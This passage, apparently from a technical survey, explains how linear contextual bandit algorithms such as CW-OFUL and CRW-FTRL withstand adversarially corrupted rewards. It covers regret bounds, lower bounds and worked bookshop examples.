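1. It computes a near-optimal experimental design, a plan for how often to try each action so that the largest uncertainty among the remaining actions is as small as possible. The plan uses only about d different actions, up to a log log factor.
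2. It tries every action in the plan at least a minimum number of times and averages the rewards for each.
3. It fits the coefficients using this phase's data only, and drops actions that are worse than the best by more than a threshold. The threshold includes an allowance for corruption.
4. It doubles the scale of the plan and starts the next phase.

The plan has no rarely played actions for the adversary to target. In a phase of scale m, corruption shifts the estimates by at most about d^{3/2}C/m. Multiplying this by the length of the phase gives a loss of about d^{3/2}C per phase, and there are only about log T phases. If the learner does not know C, the regret grows by a further C². The method cannot handle contexts that change from round to round, because the learner may never see the same feature vector twice.

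### Defences for changing contexts

Bogunovic and colleagues also show that learning can be robust without deliberate exploration if the contexts are diverse enough. A learner that always picks the action with the highest estimate then has an additive bound divided by λ₀, a measure of diversity, so the bound is meaningless when λ₀ = 0. Ding and colleagues object that the diversity assumption rarely holds, because the vectors a bandit algorithm chooses are usually highly skewed.

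Two papers from 2021, *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Zhao, Zhou and Gu) and one by Ding and colleagues, avoid the diversity assumption by widening OFUL's confidence set. If the corruption level is known, the corruption term is of order dC_∞√T in the first paper and dC√T in the second. If it is unknown, Zhao and colleagues adapt the idea of layers. In each round, their algorithm chooses level ℓ with probability 2^−ℓ and acts optimistically on a confidence set that combines two ellipsoids. One uses all the data and has a radius widened by 2^ℓ√d. The other uses only the data from that level, which contain little corruption if 2^ℓ is at least C_∞. The right level comes up only about once in C_∞ rounds, which adds another factor of C_∞ to the regret. The resulting bound grows more slowly than T only if C_∞ grows more slowly than T^{1/4}.

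Ding and colleagues instead divide the rounds into epochs and use Exp3 to choose a guess for C in each one, from 0 and the powers of 2. Their bound is of order T^{3/4} even on clean data. Zhao and colleagues dispute the proof because it uses a bound for a learner that makes the right guess in every epoch, which they argue does not cover a learner that switches between guesses.

Zhao and colleagues also tested their methods in a simulation with 20 features and 20 actions per round. The adversary reversed the sign of every coefficient in the first rounds only. Averaged over ten runs, the multi-level method had much lower regret than OFUL at corruption levels of 180 and above, and only slightly more regret than the version that knows C_∞. On clean data it did worse than OFUL. The simulation was designed to be hard for ordinary regression. The action sets varied during the attack, so the learner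 picked up the false coefficients quickly. The sets then stayed fixed, so the learner had little chance to correct its estimates.

Wei and colleagues were the first to obtain an additive bound for changing contexts without special assumptions about the contexts or the form of the corruption. Their algorithm, Robust VOFUL, adapts a clipping technique that others had developed to exploit low-variance rewards. But it must find the best action over a nonconvex confidence set, the intersection of exponentially many sets, and no efficient way to do this is known. Its bound also includes high powers of d. With d = 20, d⁴ is 160,000, so the guarantee is of little practical use even with unlimited computing time.

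The table gives the worst-case regret of these methods, omitting constants and logarithmic factors in T. None of the listed methods for arbitrarily changing contexts has both an additive bound and an efficient algorithm. Uncertainty weighting achieved both in 2022.

| Method | Actions | Knows the budget? | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues, layers | k separate actions | No | k^{1.5}·C_∞√T, for C_∞ ≥ 1 |
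| Gupta and colleagues, BARBAR | k separate actions | No | √(kT) + kC_∞ |
| Bogunovic and colleagues, phased elimination | Fixed set of k vectors | Yes | √(dT log k) + d^{3/2}C |
| Bogunovic and colleagues, phased elimination | Fixed set of k vectors | No | √(dT log k) + d^{3/2}C + C², for C up to about √T/d |
| Bogunovic and colleagues, greedy | Changing, diverse contexts | No | (√(dT) + C)/λ₀ |
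| Zhao and colleagues, wider radius | Changing contexts | Yes | d√T + dC_∞√T |
| Zhao and colleagues, multi-level | Changing contexts | No | dC_∞²√T, for C_∞ ≥ 1 |
| Ding and colleagues, wider radius | Changing contexts | Yes | d√T + dC√T |
| Ding and colleagues, two layers | Changing contexts | No | √d(1 + C)T^{3/4} + d^{3/2}C·T^{1/4} (disputed) |
| Wei and colleagues, Robust VOFUL | Changing contexts | Yes | d^{4.5}√T + d⁴C_∞ (not efficient) |

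## How does uncertainty weighting protect a linear contextual bandit?

CW-OFUL (Confidence-Weighted OFUL), which He and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the algorithm that combined an additive bound with fast computation. It keeps OFUL's optimistic choice of actions and changes only the regression. A falsified observation can shift the estimate most where uncertainty is large, so CW-OFUL gives observations there a weight small enough to cap the shift.

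### The algorithm

The learner starts with three numbers: the ridge penalty λ, the confidence radius β and a threshold α. In round t it does the following:

1. It computes the weighted matrix Σ_t = λI + w₁x₁x₁ᵀ + … + w_{t−1}x_{t−1}x_{t−1}ᵀ.
2. It computes the estimate θ_t = Σ_t⁻¹(w₁r₁x₁ + … + w_{t−1}r_{t−1}x_{t−1}), where r_i is now the observed reward, including any corruption.
3. It receives D_t and chooses the x_t in D_t with the largest ⟨θ_t, x⟩ + β‖x‖_{Σ_t⁻¹}.
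4. It gives the new observation the weight w_t = min(1, α/‖x_t‖_{Σ_t⁻¹}).
5. It observes the reward and adds the observation to its data.

The first two steps solve a weighted ridge regression, which minimizes λ‖θ‖² plus the weighted sum of squared prediction errors. An observation with weight 0.2 counts as a fifth of an observation in both the estimate and Σ. If α is so large that every weight is 1, the algorithm is OFUL.

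In the earlier bookshop example, the matrix has entries 100 for crime novels and 4 for poetry, and the uncertainties are 0.1 and 0.5. With α = 0.1, a crime novel gets weight 1 and a poetry book gets weight 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. One false click on the poetry book then shifts its estimate by 0.2/4.2 ≈ 0.05, compared with 1/5 = 0.2 in ordinary regression. Weight times uncertainty is 0.1 for both books. The rule in step 4 sets each weight to the largest value, up to 1, that keeps this product at or below α.

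The learner sets each weight once, using the value of Σ_t when it chose the action. Each round therefore adds a single term to the matrix, and the computation needed to update the estimate does not grow with the amount of data. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (Tani and Futami, 2026) contrasts this with a later robust method that must solve an optimization problem over all past observations in every round.

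### Why uncertainty appears in both the bonus and the weight

An action's uncertainty is large when the learner has few observations of similar actions. OFUL adds a bonus for such an action because it may be much better than its estimate suggests. The next observation will also move that estimate a long way, because there is little other data to offset a false reward. OFUL therefore tends to choose the actions on which corruption is most effective.

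The learner cannot avoid those actions, because one of them may be the best, and it cannot ignore their rewards either. An observation with weight 0 would leave Σ unchanged, so the bonus would stay just as large and the learner might choose the same action forever. CW-OFUL still tries the poetry book, but it needs several ratings of the book to give them as much total weight as OFUL would give one.

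A similar danger arises when an algorithm chooses actions at random and divides each observed reward by the probability of the chosen action. If that probability is 1%, a corruption of 0.5 in the reward enters the estimate as 50. Di and Gu study linear bandits whose true coefficients change adversarially from round to round. They replace this division with an estimator whose sensitivity to corruption does not grow as actions become rarer.

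### Keeping the true coefficients in the confidence set

The regret bound requires a radius β large enough for the confidence set to contain θ\*. As in ordinary regression, the error of the estimate has three parts:

θ_t − θ\* = Σ_t⁻¹(w₁η₁x₁ + … + w_{t−1}η_{t−1}x_{t−1}) + Σ_t⁻¹(w₁c₁x₁ + … + w_{t−1}c_{t−1}x_{t−1}) − λΣ_t⁻¹θ\*.

The second part comes from corruption. Its length, measured as in the confidence set, is at most

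|c₁|·w₁‖x₁‖_{Σ_t⁻¹} + … + |c_{t−1}|·w_{t−1}‖x_{t−1}‖_{Σ_t⁻¹}.

When the learner set the weight for x_i, the weight times the uncertainty of x_i under Σ_i was at most α. The matrix only grows over time, so this product is no larger under Σ_t. Each falsification therefore contributes at most α|c_i|, and together they contribute at most αC. The corresponding bound for OFUL is C.

The first part comes from noise. The theorem of Abbasi-Yadkori et al. covers unweighted regression, so the weights might be a problem. He et al. convert the weighted problem into an unweighted one by replacing each vector x_i with √w_i·x_i and each noise term η_i with √w_i·η_i. Because no weight exceeds 1, the new vectors are no longer than the old ones and the new noise is no larger in scale.

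The argument also requires the learner to fix w_i before using the reward, so that the noise still has mean zero given the weight. If the learner instead gave less weight to surprisingly high rewards, the weighted noise would be negative on average and the estimate would be biased even on clean data.

The third part, from the ridge penalty, is at most √λ·S, as before. With probability at least 1 − δ, the set therefore contains θ\* in every round if

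β = R√( d ln((1 + TL²/λ)/δ) ) + √λ S + αC,

which is about √d + αC when λ, R and S are constants.

### Adding up the bonuses

As long as θ\* lies in the confidence set, the loss in round t is at most 2β‖x_t‖_{Σ_t⁻¹}, for the same reason as in OFUL. Bounding the total loss then requires a bound on the sum of the uncertainties ‖x_t‖_{Σ_t⁻¹}. The elliptical potential lemma again limits the sum of their squares, each capped at 1, to about d, up to a logarithmic factor.

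*Almost Optimal Batch-Regret Tradeoff for Batch Linear Contextual Bandits* (2021) shows how the determinant bounds this sum. A vector with squared uncertainty z adds ln(1 + z) to the log-determinant, and for z between 0 and 1 this is at least z/2. The sum of the squared uncertainties is therefore at most twice the total growth of the log-determinant. For example, with λ = 1 and a single feature that always equals 1, the squared uncertainties are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which sum to about ln T over T rounds.

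CW-OFUL adds some vectors to the matrix at less than full weight, so the lemma does not apply directly. To handle this, He and colleagues divide the rounds into two groups. No weight is much smaller than α, but they reject treating every observation as if it had weight α because this brings a factor of √T back into the corruption term.

The uncertainties in the rounds with full weight can be bounded using a smaller matrix built from these rounds alone. Leaving out the other rounds can only increase the uncertainties, so any upper bound under the smaller matrix also holds under the full one. All vectors in the smaller matrix have weight 1, so by the lemma, the sum of their squared uncertainties is at most about d. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the sum of the uncertainties themselves by about √(dT).

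In the down-weighted rounds, the weight times the uncertainty is exactly α. The uncertainty can therefore be rewritten as

‖x_t‖_{Σ_t⁻¹} = w_t‖x_t‖²_{Σ_t⁻¹} / α.

The numerator is the squared uncertainty of the rescaled vector √w_t·x_t, which is the vector that enters the matrix. The lemma applies to these rescaled vectors, so the numerators add up to about d and the uncertainties to about d/α, a bound that does not contain T. Because the weights turn each uncertainty into a square, the Cauchy–Schwarz step that produced the factor √T is no longer needed.

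The bound also limits the number of down-weighted rounds. Each has an uncertainty above α, and these uncertainties sum to at most about d/α, so there are at most about d/α² such rounds. If α is √d/C, this limit is about C², ignoring logarithms, however long the learner runs.

### Choosing the threshold

The regret is at most of order β times the sum of the uncertainties:

(√d + αC)·(√(dT) + d/α) = d√T + αC√(dT) + d^{1.5}/α + dC.

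The threshold α appears in the two middle terms. A large α lets corruption into the estimate and widens the confidence set, while a small α wastes genuine observations. With α = √d/C, the second term equals d√T and the third equals dC, so the regret is

Õ(d√T + dC).

The theorem uses α = (R√d + √λS)/C and λ = R²/S², which gives the same order. With this choice, αC equals R√d + √λS, so allowing for corruption at most doubles the radius. The guarantee holds against a strong adversary, even when the action sets change arbitrarily or are infinite. Its first term is the benchmark for clean data, and its second has the smallest order that any algorithm can guarantee. The learner must know C or an upper bound on it to set α and β.

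Take d = 10, T = 1,000,000 and C = 1,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds are as follows:

- The additive bound d√T + dC is 10,000 + 10,000 = 20,000, or 0.02 per round.
- The multiplicative bound d√T + dC√T is 10,000 + 10,000,000, or about 10 per round. If expected rewards lie between −1 and 1, a round can cost at most 2, so this bound guarantees nothing.
- The bound d√T + √(dCT), for OFUL with a radius widened by √C, is 10,000 + 100,000 = 110,000. It requires that no single falsification exceed 1.

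The threshold √d/C is about 0.003 in this example. Making it ten times larger or smaller raises the sum of the four terms from 40,000 to 121,000.

The constants and logarithms are not negligible. In full, the bound in the proof is

2β√( 2dT ln(1 + TL²/λ) ) + (2 + 2β/α)·2d ln(1 + TL²/λ).

For the same d, T and C, with R = S = L = λ = 1 and a 1% chance of failure, this comes to about 3.1 million, more than the 2 million the learner could lose by choosing the worst action every time. After 100 million rounds, the bound is about 11 million out of a possible 200 million, so it is informative by then. OFUL with a radius widened by C still has no useful guarantee at that point.

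Practitioners can often use a smaller confidence radius than the theory requires. Kim, Lee and Yun (2026), in *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits*, ran CW-OFUL as a baseline in simulations with corruption. They cut every algorithm's radius to an eighth, reasoning that the exact theoretical settings may be too conservative. The theorem doesn't cover the smaller radius.

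### The attack that no radius could stop

Wei and colleagues' example against OFUL shows the effect of the weights. During the first 100 rounds, when the actions are ±1, the adversary uses a corruption budget of 200 to reverse the apparent sign of the only coefficient. OFUL's regret over a million rounds is then about 20,200, whatever its confidence radius.

CW-OFUL with R = S = λ = 1 uses α = 2/200 = 0.01. The first false observation has an uncertainty of 1 and gets a weight of 0.01. The weights then rise slowly, to about 0.015 by round 100. The 100 false observations have a total weight of only about 1.25.

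In the later rounds, the rewards are genuine but the actions are only ±0.01. Their uncertainty is 0.01/1.5 ≈ 0.007, which is below α, so these observations get full weight from the start. Each contributes 0.01² = 0.0001 to the regression, and about 12,500 of them are enough to cancel the false data. The learner loses about 200 in the first phase and 12,500 × 0.02 = 250 in the second, or about 450 in total.

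CW-OFUL gave the false rewards in this example little weight because it had no earlier data when they arrived. It would have given 100 genuine rewards the same weights at that point, so it did not identify the rewards as false.

### The price in slower learning

Uncorrupted early observations therefore also receive less weight. To measure this effect, let d = 2, R = S = λ = 1 and C = 100, so that α = (√2 + 1)/100 ≈ 0.024. Suppose the learner repeatedly plays a single action with feature vector (1, 0). Let h be the entry of Σ in that direction, which starts at 1. The uncertainty is 1/√h and the weight is α√h, so each play raises h by α√h.

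Each play raises √h by about α/2 ≈ 0.012. The action reaches full weight when 1/√h falls to α, at √h ≈ 41.4. Starting from √h = 1, this takes about 40.4/0.012, or roughly 3,350 plays. By then h is about 1,716, which OFUL would have reached after 1,715 plays. Every later play counts fully, so CW-OFUL remains about 1,600 observations behind OFUL.

With the weighted matrix, low weights keep the uncertainty high, and high uncertainty keeps the weights low. This feedback delays learning, mostly at the beginning, but does not stop it. In the down-weighted phase, √h grows in proportion to the number of plays n, so the uncertainty eventually falls like 1/n, faster than the usual 1/√n.

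The table gives the error bar for this action, β times the uncertainty, for a million rounds and a 1% chance of failure. Expected rewards lie between −1 and 1, so an error bar of 2 or more doesn't rule out any possible value.

| Plays of the action | OFUL, radius for clean data | OFUL, radius widened by √C | OFUL, radius widened by C | CW-OFUL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.70 | 1.70 | 10.7 | 4.3 |
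| 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 3.4 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 1.07 | 0.10 |

The clean radius gives the narrowest bars, but they are invalid when an adversary is present. Among the robust options, CW-OFUL's bars are always narrower than those for a radius widened by C, and they become narrower than those for a radius widened by √C after about 2,000 plays.

The delay grows with the square of the budget, because reaching full weight takes about 2/α² plays, or about 340,000 for C = 1,000. A learner whose budget far exceeds the actual corruption will therefore explore for a long time unnecessarily. If C is at most √2 + 1 ≈ 2.4 in this example, α is at least 1. Since no uncertainty exceeds 1, all weights then equal 1, and the algorithm is OFUL with a slightly wider radius.

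### A better bound when the best action stands out

The bound d√T + dC holds however close the second-best action is to the best. He and colleagues also prove a bound that improves when there is a gap. Let Δ be the smallest positive difference, over all rounds, between the expected reward of the best available action and that of another available action. If Δ is above zero, the regret is

Õ(d²/Δ + dC).

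A suboptimal choice loses at least Δ in reward, and no choice loses more than 2β times its uncertainty. The learner can therefore make mistakes only in rounds where 2β times the uncertainty is at least Δ. Suppose m of these rounds have full weight. Over those m rounds, 2β times the uncertainty sums to at least mΔ and, by the elliptical potential lemma, to at most about β√(dm). So m is at most about β²d/Δ². Substituting this into β√(dm) limits the loss in these rounds to about β²d/Δ, which is about d²/Δ because β is about √d. The down-weighted rounds add dC, as before.

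With d = 10 and Δ = 0.1, the first term is 1,000 and grows only logarithmically with T, whereas d√T is 10,000 at a million rounds. The second term does not depend on Δ. The earlier method of Zhao and colleagues has a bound of order d²C/Δ, which is a million for C = 1,000. The gap-dependent bound is of no use when some available actions are arbitrarily close to the best, as on a sphere, because Δ is then zero.

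### How this differs from weighting by variance

Earlier bandit algorithms also used weighted regression. In *Information Directed Sampling and Bandits with Heteroscedastic Noise*, Kirschner and Krause (2018) studied problems in which some actions return noisier rewards than others. They weighted each observation in inverse proportion to its noise variance, so that more precise observations counted more. In simulations by Zhao and colleagues, variance-weighted OFUL did much better than OFUL on clean data.

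Variance weights depend on how much the reward would vary if the learner repeated the same action, whereas the weights in CW-OFUL depend on uncertainty, which reflects how much the learner already knows about the action. For example, a book with very consistent ratings has low variance, but its uncertainty can still be high if it is new to the shop.

Variance weights can do harm when an adversary corrupts the data. Suppose the bookshop receives some ratings from single readers and others as averages over 100 readers. An average has a hundredth of the variance of a single rating, so it gets 100 times the weight. Falsifying one average by 0.5 therefore does as much damage as falsifying 100 single ratings by the same amount, though the publisher has to change only one observation. Kim and colleagues warn that an observation with little noise can still be corrupt, and that extra weight increases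 the influence of the corruption.

One method combines the two kinds of weight. In the linear case, it weights each observation by the smaller of 1/σ² and α/uncertainty, where σ² is the noise variance, which the learner observes after each round. A precise observation gets extra weight only once the learner knows enough about the action, and the product of weight and uncertainty never exceeds α. The regret is then of order d√(σ₁² + … + σ_T²) + dC. The method also covers some nonlinear reward models, which require a different definition of uncertainty.

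### How this differs from removing outliers

Statisticians who suspect false data usually look for values that do not fit. In *A Class of Robust and Fully Efficient Regression Estimators*, Gervini and Yohai (2002) first fit the data with a robust method and then compute weights from the residuals, the differences between the observed and fitted values. The strictest version gives zero weight to observations with large residuals.

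CW-OFUL does not use residuals. It can compute an observation's weight before the reward arrives, so the weight does not depend on how well the reward fits the prediction. This is an advantage for click data, because a bot's click is recorded as a 1, just like a genuine click. If a book has a click rate of 10%, each genuine click has a residual of 0.9 and each non-click has a residual of −0.1. A rule that removed large residuals would delete the genuine clicks and estimate the book's click rate as zero.

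Residuals are also least informative where the learner has little data, which is where it most needs them. If it has seen only two ratings of a poetry book and one is false, the fit lies between them and neither stands out. An adversary that knows the residual limit can also keep each falsification just below it. The adversary has less direct influence on CW-OFUL's weights, because an observation's weight does not depend on its own reward. Past corruption can still affect later weights by changing which actions the learner chooses, but the bound αC holds for any sequence of actions.

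CW-OFUL has the disadvantage of ignoring evidence of corruption that would sometimes be conclusive, such as a rating of 1,000 on a scale from 0 to 1. But a learner can use uncertainty weights and also limit the effect of extreme values. Tani and Futami divide each prediction error by a scale that grows with the observation's uncertainty, then limit the influence of any error that is still large. The scale protects against corruption, much as the weights of He and colleagues do, and the limit protects against noise with extreme values.

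CW-OFUL also does not identify who is cheating in the bookshop example. *Online Corrupted User Detection and Regret Minimization* (2023) makes detection an explicit goal for recommender systems in which the same users return. Its method groups users with similar tastes and makes two estimates of each user's preferences, a robust one from the inferred group and a non-robust one. It flags a user as suspicious when the two estimates differ greatly. This requires repeated visits by identifiable users and groups with shared tastes, whereas CW-OFUL needs only the feature vectors and a bound on the total corruption.

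## Could any algorithm pay less for the corruption?

If the learner knows the budget C, the regret of CW-OFUL is of order d√T + dC. No algorithm can guarantee a lower order against a strong adversary. Against a weak adversary the corruption term can be smaller by a factor of √d, but only if the learner chooses its actions at random.

### An adversary that hides the best action

Corruption can force any algorithm to incur regret. Bogunovic and colleagues show this with two actions, one with reward 1 and the other with reward −1, and an adversary that changes every reward to 0 for the first C rounds. During those rounds, the learner cannot tell which action is better. In at least one of the two possible cases, it picks the worse action at least half the time. Each such choice adds 2 to its regret, so its regret is at least C.

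To show that the loss from corruption also grows with d, the proof uses d orthogonal actions, each with a 1 in its own coordinate and 0 elsewhere. In the bookshop, these are d books with one feature each. One book is good, and every visitor who is shown it clicks on it. Nobody clicks on the others. Whenever the shop shows the good book, the adversary deletes the click, which uses 1 unit of its budget.

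Let d = 10 and C = 1,000, and consider the first 5,000 visitors. While the adversary has budget left, the shop sees no clicks, whichever book is the good one. It shows the 10 books an average of 500 times each, so it shows at least one of them at most 500 times. If that is the good book, the adversary can delete all its clicks, and the shop loses at least 4,500 clicks. Choosing at random does not help much, because some book is still shown at most 500 times in expectation. If that book is the good one, then with probability at least 1/2 the shop shows it at most 1,000 times and loses at least 4,000 clicks.

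For general d and C, the same count gives a loss of about C(d − 1)/2, which is Ω(dC). This bound holds even if the learner knows C and the adversary's whole strategy except for which book is good. The argument requires T to be at least of order dC, since the regret cannot exceed a constant times T. The features don't help because the actions are orthogonal, so a reward for one provides no information about the others. Wang and colleagues prove the corresponding bound of Ω(kC) for k separate actions without features.

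On clean data, every algorithm has regret of at least order d√T on some problem. A guarantee for all problems must cover both this case and the hidden book, so its bound must be at least the larger of d√T and dC, apart from constants. The larger of two numbers is at least half their sum, so the bound must be at least of order d√T + dC. He and colleagues' bound for CW-OFUL therefore has the best possible order, up to logarithmic factors, and Tani and Futami still cite this rate as optimal in 2026.

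This optimality applies to the worst case over all problems and action sets. With only a few actions, the clean benchmark is below d√T. The lower bound also does not rule out better constants. In the example above, it guarantees a loss of 4,500 clicks, while dC is 10,000 and the full upper bound for CW-OFUL is far higher.

### Randomizing against a weak adversary

A weak adversary must choose its corruption before the shop draws a book. If the shop draws at random, the adversary can keep the good book hidden only by planning to delete its click for all 5,000 visitors, which makes C_∞ equal to 5,000. The shop's loss is no larger than C_∞, so the hidden-book example no longer shows that the loss from corruption must grow with d.

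Liu and colleagues use this in an algorithm called Randomized Phased Elimination. It needs a fixed set of actions, as the earlier phased elimination of Bogunovic and colleagues does. In a phase of m rounds, it works as follows:

1. It computes an optimal design, a probability distribution p over the remaining actions. With G = sum over a of p(a)·aaᵀ, the design satisfies bᵀG⁻¹b ≤ d for every remaining action b.
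2. In each round it draws an action a_t from p, independently of the earlier draws, and observes the reward r_t.
3. It estimates the coefficients as (1/m)·G⁻¹(a₁r₁ + … + a_m r_m), using only this phase's data.
4. It drops every action whose estimated reward falls short of the best by more than 8√(d log(kT/δ)/m) + 2Z/m, where k is the number of actions and Z is an allowance for corruption. It then doubles m.

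The effect of corruption depends on how strongly one observation influences the estimates. If the learner draws action a, a corruption of 1 shifts the estimated reward of b by bᵀG⁻¹a/m. The influence of a on b, defined as bᵀG⁻¹a, is at most d in absolute value, but its root mean square over actions a drawn from p is √(bᵀG⁻¹b), which is at most √d.

A strong adversary can wait for the draws with the largest influence, so the total shift can reach dC/m. A weak adversary has to commit before the draw. The expected shift in a round is at most the largest planned corruption times the average size of the influence, which cannot exceed the root mean square. Over the phase, the shift is therefore at most about √d·C_∞/m. The next phase has 2m rounds, so this error costs it a loss of order √d·C_∞. There are only about log T phases, and the total regret is

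Õ(d√T + √d·C_∞).

Under p, the shop shows each of the ten books with probability 1/10. A book's influence is 10 on itself and 0 on the others. In a phase of 1,000 rounds, a strong adversary with a budget of 50 can lower the good book's estimate by 10 × 50/1,000 = 0.5. A weak adversary with C_∞ = 50 can plan deletions in only 50 rounds. The shop shows the good book in about 5 of them, so the estimate falls by about 0.05. The two drops differ by a factor of d rather than √d because the average influence is only 1. If the actions fill a sphere, the average influence is about 0.8√d, and the weak adversary does more damage.

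The same algorithm with Z = dC achieves Õ(d√T + dC) regret against a strong adversary. The corruption term was d^{3/2}C in the earlier version by Bogunovic and colleagues. When the number of actions k is small, the leading term falls to about √(dT log k).

The random draws in step 2 are essential. Earlier phased elimination algorithms specify only how often to play each action, so a learner could play the actions in a fixed order. A weak adversary can then predict every action, as it can with OFUL, so C_∞ can equal C. In the bookshop example, the adversary plans deletions only for the visitors who will see the good book, and the lower bound of Ω(dC) becomes Ω(dC_∞).

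Liu and colleagues conclude that every deterministic algorithm has regret of order at least d√T + dC_∞ on some problem. This lower bound applies to CW-OFUL, which always takes the action with the highest optimistic value. Its weights limit the influence of uncertain observations but do not make its choices unpredictable.

### The same factor in misspecified models

In general, no learner can keep its regret from corruption below √d·C_∞, even if it randomizes its choices. Liu and colleagues take this lower bound from work by Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2020) on misspecified linear models, where the true reward differs from a linear function by up to ε.

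The construction again hides a good action, but among far more than d candidates. A d-dimensional space contains a huge number of almost orthogonal unit vectors, with inner products of at most about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The construction uses 2T of them as the actions and sets θ\* to √d·ε times one of them. That action has reward √d·ε. For every other action, the predicted linear reward is at most about ε, so a misspecification of ε can make the true reward 0. The learner sees only zeros until it finds the good action. It can try at most half of the candidates in T rounds, so on average it loses at least about √d·εT/2.

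The adversary in this example plans its corruption without reacting to anything. The largest corruption it plans in each round is about ε, so C_∞ is about εT and the loss is of order √d·C_∞.

For misspecified models, the rate d√T + √d·εT is also achievable. Its second term is smaller than CW-OFUL's dεT by a factor of √d. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) lists several settings in which this rate is optimal.

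Randomization is not necessary to remove this factor. A misspecified model has an error of at most ε in every round, so the squared measure C_sq is at most εT. Liu and colleagues show, by adapting an existing proof, that a deterministic algorithm can achieve d√T + √d·C_sq. Whether this is better than d√T + dC depends on how the adversary spreads its corruption. Let d = 100 and T = 1,000,000:

| Corruption | dC | √d·C_sq |
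|---|---|---|
| 0.01 in every round | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a single round | 100 | 10,000 |

The factor of √d matters beyond misspecification itself, because some algorithms reduce other problems to misspecified ones. *An Improved Algorithm for Adversarial Linear Contextual Bandits via Reduction* (2025) turns a contextual problem into a linear bandit that is only approximately correct, then solves it with an algorithm that tolerates the error. If that algorithm's misspecification term is α√d·εT, the final regret is d√T + αd√T, ignoring logarithms. With the optimal α = 1, the regret is of order d√T. If the term is dεT instead, α is √d and the regret rises to d^{1.5}√T.

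The same gap appears when the misspecification of an action is at most ρ times the reward the learner loses by choosing it. This problem can be reduced to corruption, but the robust algorithm needs a budget in advance, and the total error depends on its own future choices. If its regret is A√T + B·C and ρ is at most 1/(4B), the budget C′ = A√T/B works. As long as the errors so far add up to at most C′, the regret is at most 2A√T. The errors are at most ρ times the regret, so they add up to at most C′/2 and always stay within the budget. This argument requires the regret bound to hold at every intermediate round, so Liu and colleagues assume an algorithm that does not need to know T.

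For linear bandits, A and B are both about d, so the budget is about √T and the tolerance is about 1/d. The specialized algorithm of Liu and colleagues has a tolerance of about 1/√d, and the construction with almost orthogonal actions shows why no algorithm can tolerate much more. Every bad action in that construction has an error of about ε and loses √d·ε, so ρ is about 1/√d. Setting ε = 1/√d makes the loss about 1 in almost every round. *No-Regret Linear Bandits Beyond Realizability* (2023), which introduced the problem, had conjectured that a constant ρ would be small enough, and this construction disproved the conjecture.

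### When the clean rewards are adversarial too

In an adversarial linear bandit, an adversary chooses the coefficients θ_t, which change from round to round. Regret compares the learner with the best single action in hindsight. Liu and colleagues added corruption to this problem but still measured regret in clean rewards. They again achieved d√T + √d·C_∞ against a weak adversary. Their bound against a strong adversary was √(d³T) + dC, and they left open whether the first term could be reduced to d√T.

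In October 2026, Di and Gu proved that an algorithm can incur less regret from corruption. Their algorithm, CRW-FTRL, has regret Õ(√(dT log K) + dC) for K actions and Õ(d√T + dC) for general bounded action sets. For a learner that knows the budget, the regret from corruption is therefore no larger in order of magnitude when the coefficients change than when they are fixed.

The difficulty is estimating rewards the learner did not see. An algorithm for adversarial bandits keeps a running total of each action's estimated rewards but observes only one reward per round. For separate actions, the usual estimate is the observed reward r divided by the probability p of choosing that action, and zero for all other actions. This estimate is correct on average because the learner records r/p with probability p, which averages to r.

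Suppose the bookshop shows one book with probability 0.1% in each of 100,000 rounds, so the book appears about 100 times. A strong adversary with a budget of 100 can delete a click each time the book appears. Each deletion lowers the book's total by 1,000, so the total falls by 100,000, as if the adversary had deleted a click in every round. A weak adversary has to plan its deletions, and each one has a 0.1% chance of lowering the total by 1,000. That lowers the total by 1 on average, so the weak adversary needs a budget of 100,000 to do the same damage.

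When actions have features, a corrupted reward for one action can also distort the estimates for others. Let x_i be the feature vector of action i after a change of coordinates, j the action drawn and y the observed reward. The usual estimate of action i's reward is x_iᵀG⁻¹x_j·y, where G is the average of x_l x_lᵀ over the learner's random choice of action l. If the learner draws j with a small probability p_j, x_jᵀG⁻¹x_j can be as large as 1/p_j. A false reward for a book that the shop rarely shows may then also distort the estimate for a similar book that it shows often.

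Di and Gu give every action l a radius r_l of at least 1 and use the estimate

(x_iᵀG⁻¹x_j / r_j)·y, where G = sum over l of (p_l/r_l)·x_l x_lᵀ.

The radii appear in both places, so the estimate is still correct on average when there is no corruption. The algorithm chooses the radii so that x_lᵀG⁻¹x_l ≤ r_l² for every action. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a corruption of size c shifts the estimate of action i by at most c·r_i, whichever action the learner drew. For example, if a popular book has a radius of 2, its estimate shifts by at most 2c, whether the false reward came from a popular book or a rare one. A further correction, which keeps the learner's own estimated reward stable, raises the general limit from c·r_i to 3c·r_i.

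The radius replaces the inverse probability of the drawn action in this limit, but rare actions are still vulnerable to corruption. If an action is orthogonal to all others, its radius must be at least 1/p. The radii never decrease, so corruption can lower an action's running total by at most 3C times its latest radius. CRW-FTRL compensates by giving each action a bonus of at least that amount, plus an allowance for noise and random draws. As in OFUL, the best action then stays attractive even if its data look bad.

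These bonuses would add too much regret if the learner often chose actions with large radii, but an action's radius is large only when its probability is small. Suppose the probability of an orthogonal action falls from p to p/2 and its radius rises from 1/p to 2/p. The increase of 1/p, weighted by the new probability p/2, is 1/2, so each halving adds about C/2 to the regret, up to a constant factor. The algorithm keeps every probability above 1/(4KT), so only about log(KT) halvings are possible. For general features, Di and Gu use the logarithm of a determinant, much as in the analysis of OFUL, to bound the added regret by about dC.

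The version for general action sets is not computationally efficient because it replaces the set with a fine grid of actions and runs the algorithm on the grid. The regret depends on the number of actions only through its logarithm, so a grid of T^d points adds only a factor of about d inside the square root. But the algorithm has to handle a probability, a radius and a reward estimate for every point, and with d = 10 and a million rounds, the grid has 10⁶⁰ points. Liu and colleagues have a polynomial-time method for strong corruption, but its regret is d³√T + d^{5/2}C, and no known efficient algorithm achieves the optimal rate.

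### Action sets that change every round

The table gives the best possible corruption term for each setting when the learner knows the budget, ignoring logarithms and computing time. The other term is d√T in every setting.

| Available actions | True coefficients | Strong adversary | Weak adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | dC | √d·C_∞ |
| Fixed | Chosen by an adversary each round | dC | √d·C_∞ |
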